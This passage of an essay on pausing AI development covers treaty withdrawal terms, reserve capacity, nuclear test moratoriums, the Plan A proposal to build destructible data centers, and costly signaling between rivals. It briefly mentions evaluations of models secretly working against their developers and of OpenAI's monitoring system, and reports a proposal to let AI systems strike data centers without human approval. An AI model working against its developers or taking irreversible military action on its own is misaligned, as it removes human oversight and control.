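The authors intend the halt to end when AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest conditions such as a research field that has been solving alignment problems for years, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. They leave the exact conditions open and accept that governments might add others, including a solution to unemployment caused by AI. Each additional condition would give someone another reason to argue for continuing the halt. The authors think it is safer to make the halt too long than too short, because governments could end a long halt early but might be unable to recover from a short one.

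A country could withdraw from the proposed treaty if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, a standard phrase in arms control. It would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, it would have to send its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment to a place the Council approved, or make them permanently unusable. After it withdrew, if there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, other countries could sabotage its AI work or attack its data centers as a last resort. The authors acknowledge that these terms go beyond the withdrawal provisions they could readily find in earlier treaties.

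Withdrawal would therefore end a country's obligations without enabling it to resume. The reason given is that if one country left to race for superintelligence, others might follow, and North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed that sanctions may not stop a determined state. But Galbraith's argument about the Security Council applies here too, since a government that can't safely change its mind has more reason not to sign. The terms suit countries that fear superintelligence more than they fear each other. A government unsure about the danger would probably want an easier exit.

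The authors also mention hardware locks, which they left out of the draft. New chips would run only while several countries kept renewing their approval. The locks could avoid the weakness of the Iran clause because the restriction would return physically as well as legally. But another country could also switch off a party's chips during an unrelated dispute, which is a good reason to refuse the locks.

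Without such locks, it is unclear how anyone could make the United States or China give up its chips once it had announced its withdrawal. The remaining parties could threaten sanctions or an attack, but an attack on either country would risk nuclear war. If nobody was willing to take that risk, the withdrawal terms would constrain smaller countries much more than the two with the most advanced AI.

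## Keeping the capacity to resume

The right to resume is of little use to a country that has given up its chips, as MIRI's draft treaty would require, or to a developer whose training staff have left. Both need reserve capacity, meaning staff, chips, sites or contracts kept ready so that a stopped activity can restart quickly. The United States learned this after it stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, when it kept the right to resume but let much of its capacity to test lapse.

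### The test moratorium of 1958–61

President Eisenhower stopped American nuclear tests on October 31, 1958, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would stop too while they negotiated a ban. At the end of 1959, he announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing after giving notice. For the next 20 months, it could do so without anyone else's consent.

But the United States did little to stay ready to test nuclear weapons. From June 1960 until early 1961, the budget for the Nevada Test Site included nothing for readiness. The money went to research on detecting underground explosions. In January 1961, General Alfred Starbird of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed the weapons, asked officials in Nevada to do what they could despite the budget. He wanted to be able to carry out about six of the most important underground tests within three to six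 months, without giving anyone the impression that tests were imminent. In April, the Livermore weapons laboratory reported that readiness had declined since August 1960.

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on September 1, 1961, and set off more than 50 explosions in about two months, including the largest in history, at roughly 50 megatons. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have started while their diplomats were still negotiating. Americans had wanted to resume as well. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes pressure on both Eisenhower and Kennedy to allow tests of small battlefield weapons.

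President Kennedy ordered underground tests on September 5. The first took place ten days later, but its yield was only 2.6 kilotons, about a twenty-thousandth of the largest Soviet test's. The American atmospheric series didn't begin until April 25, 1962, 236 days after the first Soviet test.

Lack of readiness explains only part of that delay. Kennedy still hoped for a treaty. He announced preparations for atmospheric tests in November but did not announce his decision to hold them until March. The military also had to form a new task force, and Britain had to agree to let the United States use Christmas Island in the Pacific. One AEC official thought in September that the United States could quickly stage one or two atmospheric tests in Nevada. Resuming took two weeks for a single small test but nearly eight months for a full series, which included 29 bombs dropped from aircraft and five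 high-altitude explosions, according to the Defense Nuclear Agency.

The United States had plenty of bombs, but a test was useful only if instruments recorded it. McGuire directed the Los Alamos laboratory's measurements on Christmas Island. The editor of his memoir, *The Last Big Bang*, explains that McGuire made the final decision on whether to detonate each device because collecting data was the tests' sole purpose.

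When Kennedy announced the atmospheric tests, he explained why he wouldn't accept another informal moratorium. He said a free society can't keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that may never happen. His government had considered keeping the laboratories on standby and found it "impossible of execution".

### Thirty years of readiness

A year later, the United States tried to keep the capacity to resume anyway. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, supported it on four conditions, which Kennedy accepted. The government would continue a vigorous programme of underground tests, keep its weapons laboratories modern enough to attract good scientists, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its ability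 to detect Soviet violations.

To stay ready, the government maintained a base on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific and turned three large jets into flying laboratories. The scientists also used the jets to observe solar eclipses. Observing an eclipse, like observing a nuclear test, requires a crew to have its instruments working in the right place at an exact moment, so the flights kept the teams in practice and produced useful research.

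The total cost is hard to calculate because two agencies shared it. Under a 1965 agreement, the Defense Department provided aircraft, ships, long-distance communications and weather data, while the AEC was responsible for assembling and firing the devices. The United States paid to maintain this capability for three decades. The Joint Chiefs were still reviewing it in 1977, when they judged the readiness adequate, and Congress stopped funding the mission on Johnston Atoll only in 1993. The United States never tested in the atmosphere again, so it never used the capability, although the Senate might not have approved the treaty without it.

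The underground tests did more to preserve designers' skills, but they also undermined the restraint, because testing never really stopped. The United States carried out more than 700 of them after the treaty, about twice as many tests as in all the years before.

### What an AI developer can keep

A developer that pauses research can move its chips to serving customers and safety work, as the AI Futures Project proposes, or donate the share meant for safety work to nonprofits. The engineers who run the chips then stay employed.

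The developer can recall chips from safety research within days. It can recall chips from customers only as fast as their contracts allow, so it should sell some of the capacity under contracts it can end at short notice, probably at a lower price. It also has to keep thousands of chips joined by very fast connections, because a large pretraining run needs them, even though chips scattered across many buildings can serve customers. If a developer had cut research to 5% of its compute and then returned to 50%, it would have ten times as much compute for research. By the square-root rule in Gan's model, research would go about three times as fast.

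Unfinished data centers need a different kind of reserve, which is the contracts for completing them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its value. If a developer sees a 50% chance of wanting such a site after a two-year pause, and giving up its contracts would delay the site by a year, then keeping them is worth up to $250 million, or about $10 million for each month of the pause. This is far below what SemiAnalysis's revenue figure implies, probably because Carnegie subtracts running costs and treats late revenue as delayed rather than lost.

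Saved models are much cheaper to keep. A checkpoint is a copy of a model partway through training, together with the data that the training program needs to continue. A checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up about 14 terabytes and costs a few hundred dollars a month to store. Protecting it from theft costs far more. A checkpoint also loses value over time. If a developer has saved three months of training and its compute doubles every six months, after an 18-month pause it could repeat those three months in about 11 days. By then it would probably prefer to start again with better methods.

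Staff are the most expensive resource to keep in reserve for a developer that isn't building anything. If 200 training specialists each cost an invented but plausible $1 million a year, keeping them for two years costs $400 million. They can offset some of that cost by improving security, monitoring models or making existing ones cheaper to run. Kennedy's objection still applies, because people who joined to build the best model may not want to wait. But the eclipse flights suggest that other work can keep a team together if it is interesting and uses the same skills.

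Small training runs would keep those skills fresher. During the moratorium, Los Alamos carried out 35 similarly small experiments to check whether weapons could go off by accident. So little nuclear material reacted that each experiment released less energy than a pound of explosive. AI researchers could use small runs to check that their tools still work and to train new colleagues. However, they also use small runs to find methods for large ones. A developer that made unlimited small runs during a pause could finish it with a much better model design, just as the weapons laboratories kept improving bombs through underground tests.

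The restart times below are rough estimates, and they assume that the developer already has permission.

| Reserve | What it preserves | Main cost | Time to restart research | What a rival would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips serving customers | Chips, sites and income | Lower prices for short-notice contracts | Days to months | Customers losing service |
| Chips doing safety research | Chips and research staff | Lost sales | Days | Little, without inspectors |
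| Chip and power contracts | A place in the queue | Deposits and minimum payments | About two months for a half-built site | Construction |
| Checkpoints | Finished training | Security | Days, if the chips are ready | Almost nothing |
| Teams on other work | Skills | Salaries | Weeks | Staff changing projects, perhaps |
| Small training runs | Skills and working tools | Compute, and weaker restraint | Days to weeks | Little, without inspectors |

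### The same reserves help a cheater

A rival that planned to break an agreement would want everything in that table. It could keep its chips running for customers, its staff together and its checkpoints safe, then resume before anyone was ready to respond. The Soviet Union did roughly this with nuclear testing in 1961.

Suppose two countries each need three months to restart training. If one prepares in secret and the other finds out only when training begins, the cheater gets a three-month head start. If the other country sees the preparations on the first day and responds at once, neither gets ahead. A short restart time therefore protects a country against surprise, and visible preparations protect both countries. A long restart time is safe only if a country is confident it will get a warning.

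Reserves that grow during an agreement create another danger. If both countries keep adding chips while they hold back research, the compute overhang makes any later race much faster. The most ambitious attempt to deal with this is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published on July 9, 2026, according to Axios.

### Plan A's disposable data centers

Plan A begins with a US-Chinese agreement to pause all new training runs, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*. The two governments track down existing chips, move them to data centers that both can inspect, and later allow training under joint rules. The project estimates that the inspectors would account for 98.5% of chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

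*Plan A* expects the agreement to be fragile. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the plan's co-authors, puts the chance that the agreement collapses or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50%, equivalent to almost 7% a year.

They nevertheless want both countries to build far more compute. Inspectors can count and guard chips, while a better algorithm can leak to a secret project. Extra compute also lets developers accept a "safety tax", the loss of efficiency from using a safer method. For example, a model that reasons in readable text may need more computing than one whose reasoning nobody can follow.

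If the agreement then failed, the countries would race with much more compute than when they stopped. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that they might have ten or even a hundred times as much. So Plan A would have them destroy whatever they had built since the agreement.

The United States would put its new data centers in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada, to make them easy to destroy. American forces couldn't defend a site in Mongolia against China, but they could wreck it as they left. The co-author thinks sites further from the rival would be more dangerous, because a country might fight for them, seize them intact or decide they weren't worth attacking. Each country would also control hardware locks on the other's chips, like the locks MIRI considered.

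Each country would keep a protected stock of chips, called cold storage, in proportion to what it had before the agreement. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research organisation Forethought, gives the shares as 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. By 2040, their shares of all working compute would be 35%, 20% and 45%. After the working chips were destroyed, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much, the same ratio as before the agreement. Over time, the countries could also store chips that can run only one safe model, because its weights are built into the hardware.

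Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Under Plan A, the two countries would instead agree in advance on what each may destroy of the other's and what each may keep.

### Would anyone press the button?

Forethought supports slowing AI down but compares the new compute to dry tinder. In Plan A, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes runaway AI progress about five times as fast. By that estimate, a burst of progress that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

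Those times are probably too short, because some experiments take a week however many chips one has, as a commenter on the forum version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out. Under Gan's square-root rule, the year would shrink to about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Even five weeks is less than the 65 days the Iran snap-back procedure took, so governments would have to detect a violation and act on it far faster than they usually do.

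Forethought thinks a country that caught the other cheating might choose not to act at all. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation and so doesn't attack. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage a country from destroying a cheater's data centers, since it would then lose its own. If the United States cheated, destroying the data centers would also return China to its old disadvantage, and the Americans might already have copied their new model to a safe place. To prevent a quick recovery, the two countries would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

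Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without waiting for human approval. This would solve the problem of hesitation, but it would let AI make an irreversible military decision under an agreement meant to keep AI under control.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's, China might also gain by destroying both countries' chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Governments would also have to rely on experts who disagree to tell them that AI progress had become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. A Plan A author replied that openness and mutual vulnerability would still improve on having no agreement, and invited suggestions for a better procedure.

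If both countries destroyed the chips, Plan A could restore the earlier balance of compute but not the American lead in knowledge. The plan makes AI research public, so China would have caught up on algorithms, and probably on chip technology too.

Forethought would prefer to stop building chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Its reason is that countries can add compute later but will be very reluctant to destroy data centers they have already built. This path isn't fully reversible either, because nobody can take back a better algorithm once people know it.

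A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested going further and destroying the chip factories at the start, so that rebuilding might take 10 to 20 years if the agreement failed. A Plan A author said this might be as good or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then have a much larger advantage.

How much it matters that retained capacity could make a later race faster depends on the danger without an agreement. If an unrestrained race were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster race could hardly increase the risk, but if the figure were 10%, it could increase the risk a lot. Plan A is closer to the pessimistic end. Kokotajlo still gives the plan about a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe if countries adopt it, and Plan A puts the chance that they adopt it or something like it at 5% to 20%.

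### Reserves that both sides can live with

The safest reserve is one that its owner can use quickly but can't use without others noticing. Chips that serve customers come closest. The owner earns money from them throughout the pause, and if it moves a large share back to research, users will complain within hours. A developer could hide a smaller shift by making its software more efficient, so inspectors would still have to check the totals.

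Idle chips and mothballed sites can be nearly as good if inspectors put seals on the power supply or network cables. A seal only reveals tampering and doesn't stop the owner from resuming. When North Korea removed the seals at Yongbyon in December 2002, the world knew at once, almost four years before the country's first nuclear test. An AI developer could restart much faster than that, so inspectors would need seals that report a break immediately.

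Keeping staff together on security or safety work should alarm a rival very little, since the staff can't train a frontier model without a lot of compute. Old checkpoints should cause little alarm either. Inspectors can't seal a file that its owner may have copied, but they can watch the chips needed to continue training it. Small training runs are harder for a rival to accept, because the knowledge gained from them remains after the chips are back under seal. A strict limit on their size and number would preserve some skill without letting a developer spend years improving its methods.

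The amount of reserve capacity matters as well as the type. A reserve that lets each country return to its pre-agreement position protects it if the other cheats. If the reserve keeps growing, both countries have more to fear from the agreement collapsing, and Plan A's answer to that depends on leaders destroying some of their most valuable property within days. Keeping a fixed stock of chips, either serving customers or under seal, requires much less of leaders.

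## Whether a reversible step can convince a rival

A developer that keeps its chips and staff ready can restart in days, so it risks little by pausing. A rival may therefore conclude that the pause proves little. A developer that scrapped its chips would be far more convincing, but it would also be far worse off if the rival kept going. This is a problem for anyone who hopes their own restraint will persuade others to hold back.

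### Osgood's small steps

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, thought a country could start with safe steps and gradually build up evidence of its good intentions. He set out the method, graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT), in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. The country announces a small conciliatory act, carries it out on schedule without waiting for a promise in return, and invites its rival to respond. If the rival responds, the next steps are larger, according to Common Dreams (2022). If it doesn't, the country continues for a time with steps that are no riskier. No step may leave the country unable to defend itself.

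Osgood also wanted the steps to be varied and easy to check. A suspicious rival can dismiss one gesture as a trick more easily than a long series. An AI developer that followed his advice might announce a two-week halt to one training run, then open its records to inspectors, and offer a two-month halt only after a rival had stopped something too.

### What a gesture has to cost

Small steps may prove little, because an aggressive country can take them too at little loss. Political scientists therefore look for a costly signal, an act that shows a party's intentions because a party with other intentions would not accept the loss it involves. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by accepting a loss at once, as when they mobilise troops, or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that their own citizens will punish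 them for breaking. An AI developer sinks a cost when it gives up a month of training, and it ties its hands when its chief executive makes a promise that staff, customers and legislators will remember.

Fearon mainly studied how states show resolve. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) examines how they can reassure each other, and finds that trustworthy states can do so if they will take more risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. In a 2005 book, he examines the size of the first gesture, which must be large enough that an untrustworthy state won't copy it to exploit the other side later, but small enough that a trustworthy state will risk it.

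In this theory, a trustworthy party is one that prefers to hold back if its rival does. Carlsmith explains why a country developing AI might have that preference. In his illustration, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, your country has a strong reason to rush. If the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, which may well outweigh the benefit of winning. Each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a credible signal can change the outcome.

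A government that doesn't believe AI could escape human control would race no matter what its rival did. It counts as untrustworthy in Kydd's model even if it is honest. Its rival couldn't get it to stop by signaling good intentions, because it isn't racing out of distrust.

### A step that anyone would take, and one that only some would

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's 2005 model in a laboratory. Their payoffs, multiplied by three, make a convenient example. Two countries each have a 50% chance of being trustworthy, and each knows only its own type. They choose at the same moment whether to take a first step, see what the other did, and then make the main decision, whether to hold back or race. The main decision has these payoffs:

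| Outcome of the main decision | Trustworthy country gets | Untrustworthy country gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 2 |
| It races while the other holds back | 2 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back while the other races | 0 | 0 |

The first step has the same payoffs as the main decision, multiplied by one fifth if the step is small and by two if it is large. The next table gives each country's expected total payoff from both rounds.

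| | Takes the small step | Refuses the small step | Takes the large step | Refuses the large step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy country | 2.1 | 1.4 | 5 | 4 |
| Untrustworthy country | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4 | 5 |

Both types take the small step, so it tells a rival nothing. The untrustworthy country gives up 0.2 points by not exploiting the other side at once. In return it has an even chance of exploiting a trusting rival in the main decision, which is worth 1 point. (At even odds, a trustworthy country has no preference in the main decision after an uninformative step. The example assumes that it holds back.)

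The untrustworthy country would lose 2 points by copying the large step and gain only the same 1 point, so it refuses. The trustworthy country still takes the step, because it gains an even chance of mutual restraint. A rival that sees the large step can therefore trust the country that took it.

The size a step needs depends on how much the countries trust each other beforehand. If t is the chance that the other side is trustworthy, and t is below one half, then with these payoffs only a trustworthy country takes a step of size s when

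2t < s < 2t / (1 − 2t)

If trust (t) is one third, the stakes (s) must be between about 0.67 and 2 for a step to prove something. If t is 10%, s must be between 0.2 and 0.25. Small steps can therefore prove something between very suspicious rivals, because a cheat is unlikely to find anyone to exploit. This favours steps that are easy to undo. But the range at low trust is so narrow that a government would probably miss it, since nobody can measure the stakes of an AI pause that precisely.

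The laboratory results were weaker than the theory predicts. Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, almost all students, who played for small sums. Trustworthy players made less than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest, so a cooperative first move was better evidence of trustworthiness at higher stakes. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often after first steps of intermediate size. But when t was one third, 60% to 80% of these pairs failed to cooperate in the main decision even after such steps. Low initial trust often prevented cooperation in the experiment, although Kydd had argued that it need not.

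### Kennedy's test halt of June 1963

On June 10, 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't either. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full, and the Soviet government stopped jamming most Western radio broadcasts. On June 20 the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, and on August 5 they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

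Supporters of GRIT often cite this sequence, and it fits Osgood's advice because the step was small, public and easy to reverse. It also gave up very little, since the last American series of atmospheric tests had ended the previous November and underground testing continued. An untrustworthy government could have made the same announcement, so by Kydd's logic it should have proved almost nothing.

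The speech probably improved the atmosphere more than it changed Soviet beliefs about American intentions. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had agreed to receive negotiators in Moscow before Kennedy spoke, and both men had wanted to reduce tensions since the Cuban missile crisis. The treaty also required little trust, because each country could detect the other's atmospheric tests and could keep testing underground. A gesture that gives up little may be enough when the agreement it leads to is also low-risk.

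### Gorbachev's unanswered moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, tried a step that required a much greater sacrifice. He stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him. He extended the halt several times, although the Americans carried out more than 20 tests during it. The Soviet Union resumed testing on February 26, 1987, 23 days after the first American test of that year.

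Gorbachev did most of what Osgood recommended. He announced the halt in testing and continued it for almost 19 months, although the United States never joined. In July 1986, he also made it easier to check by letting American scientists install seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

The Reagan administration doubted that the Soviet testing moratorium was much of a sacrifice, since the Soviet Union had tested heavily just before it began, and doubted that anyone could verify a ban. American officials also had reason to be wary of informal moratoriums because the Soviet Union had suddenly resumed testing in 1961. Above all, they wanted to keep testing to make sure their weapons worked and to develop new ones, and more proof of Soviet sincerity wouldn't have removed that reason.

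The halt had some effect on other Americans. In August 1986, the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests, though it dropped the demand before Reagan met Gorbachev in October. A gesture can therefore put pressure on a rival's government through its legislators even if it doesn't persuade the government. An AI developer that pauses might similarly influence a competitor's staff.

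Western governments became more confident about Gorbachev after he took steps that were harder to fake or undo. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 troops, and in 1989 he let communist governments in Eastern Europe fall. Kydd uses Gorbachev's reassurance of the West as a case study for his theory, and this part of the record supports it.

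### The withdrawals of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove such weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took bombers off alert. He had not negotiated any of this, but he asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar withdrawals and a new one-year halt to nuclear testing.

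The two leaders removed thousands of weapons from service far faster than a treaty could have. Some of the steps were close to permanent, but others were reversible, since Bush said the sea-based warheads he didn't destroy would stay in storage in case of a crisis.

Bush gave up weapons that were losing their purpose, because the Warsaw Pact had dissolved that summer and American short-range missiles in Germany had few sensible targets left. He also feared that the Soviet government might lose control of its weapons after the failed coup in August, and Gorbachev shared that worry. As in 1963, both sides already wanted roughly the same thing, and an informal step let them get it quickly. But they had not agreed on inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all of its promises.

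The 1985 halt required the largest sacrifice of these first steps, and it was the only one the other side refused to match. Three cases can't settle the question, but they suggest that what a rival wants matters at least as much as how much the first side gives up.

### Anthropic's evaluators and OpenAI's reply

The clearest attempt by AI developers to match each other's commitments concerns openness. In his September 12 essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day. Admitting evaluators doesn't slow a company down, but if the company did slow down, they might be able to confirm it to rivals.

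Anthropic began to keep its promise 33 days later. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can object to in public. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues.

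METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Another evaluator, SecureBio, is reviewing only biological and chemical risks and needs approval to publish. Anthropic also chose its own evaluators. It has therefore carried out most of its commitment, at least with METR.

OpenAI's version came on November 16, 65 days after Altman's pledge, and was narrower. It signed agreements with four organisations:

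| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, and a test of its monitoring | The first phase covers only one run |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; conversations mainly with approved staff |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A six-week pilot |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

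Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can also withhold information for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A researcher told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

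OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It is giving METR real freedom to set priorities within the chosen run, but this isn't the employee-like access that Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that OpenAI hasn't met the pledge. OpenAI matched Anthropic's statement within a day, but two months later it had matched only part of what Anthropic did.

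Anthropic's example may not have been the main reason even for that part. Before either pledge, OpenAI had let one researcher each from METR and Redwood examine its monitoring system from July 21 to August 11. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but could publish only a summary, and they couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presented the November programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on outside assessment that it signed in September. OpenAI was under pressure from the government and the public after the attack on Hugging Face, so it might have admitted assessors anyway.

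In Fearon's terms, Altman tied OpenAI's hands with a public promise, but the penalty for falling short has so far been mostly criticism. A rival would want a larger penalty or better evidence before relying on a similar promise to pause.

### Costly while it lasts

A step that is easy to end might still convince a rival if it requires a large sacrifice every month. A developer that stops training gives up progress for as long as the pause lasts, even if it could restart within a week. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) calls costs that a party pays over time "installment costs", and gives the example of maintaining a military base in an ally's country.

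In the worked example with even odds, an untrustworthy country would give up as much as 1 point for the chance to exploit a trusting rival. If it loses 0.2 points for each month of a pause, it would pause for four months to appear trustworthy, but not for six. A rival that waits six months before responding can therefore tell a trustworthy country from an untrustworthy one, even though the country that paused could have restarted on any day. The signal comes from the months in which the country chose not to restart, so making a restart easier doesn't weaken it.

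The trustworthy country also loses those six months, while its rival may still be racing. If China needs 12 months to catch up, the United States could lose six and stay ahead, but a leading company whose rivals need less than two months could not. Companies would need to start with a shorter pause and expect an answer within weeks, or make their pauses conditional on each other from the start.

A pause is also less convincing to a rival if the developer has protected itself from the losses it would cause. For example, OpenAI's restriction of Astra in August left few chips idle. That was sensible management, but it gave a rival little reason to believe that OpenAI would accept a real sacrifice. Selling the spare computing to customers has a similar drawback, although the developer still gives up research progress. The best reserves for a convincing pause keep the developer able to restart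 but replace little of what it gives up by pausing.

Rivals also have to be able to see the pause. Seismometers let outsiders check Gorbachev's claim that his test site was quiet, but nobody outside a company can easily tell whether a large training run has begun. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model can't show what happened earlier in its development or how well the company's controls worked. Such tests couldn't confirm a pause in training either. METR's staff at Anthropic could in principle confirm that pretraining hasn't started, but their agreement may not let them say so. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company can't share publicly. Gan estimates that the longer a joint pause lasted, the faster inspectors would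 have to catch cheating.

Even a visible and expensive pause gives rivals little evidence that it will last through next month. Quek points out that if a party can stop paying installments, others will doubt that it will keep paying, and suggests that it may need to tie its hands as well. A developer could do this by promising 30 days' notice before it resumes and letting evaluators announce any breach. It would restart more slowly, but its rivals would get a warning.

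In experiments, Quek asked 1,707 American adults how likely a country was to carry out a threat after it had paid different kinds of costs. High installment costs made the threat more believable than a free signal did, but low ones didn't. Only costs that the country could recover by keeping its word helped even when they were low. A developer could apply this by depositing money with a third party and getting it back only after completing a promised pause. It could still restart early by giving up the deposit, so the pause would remain reversible at a known price. However, the participants were judging threats of war between imaginary countries, and a rival AI company with billions of dollars at stake may be harder to convince.
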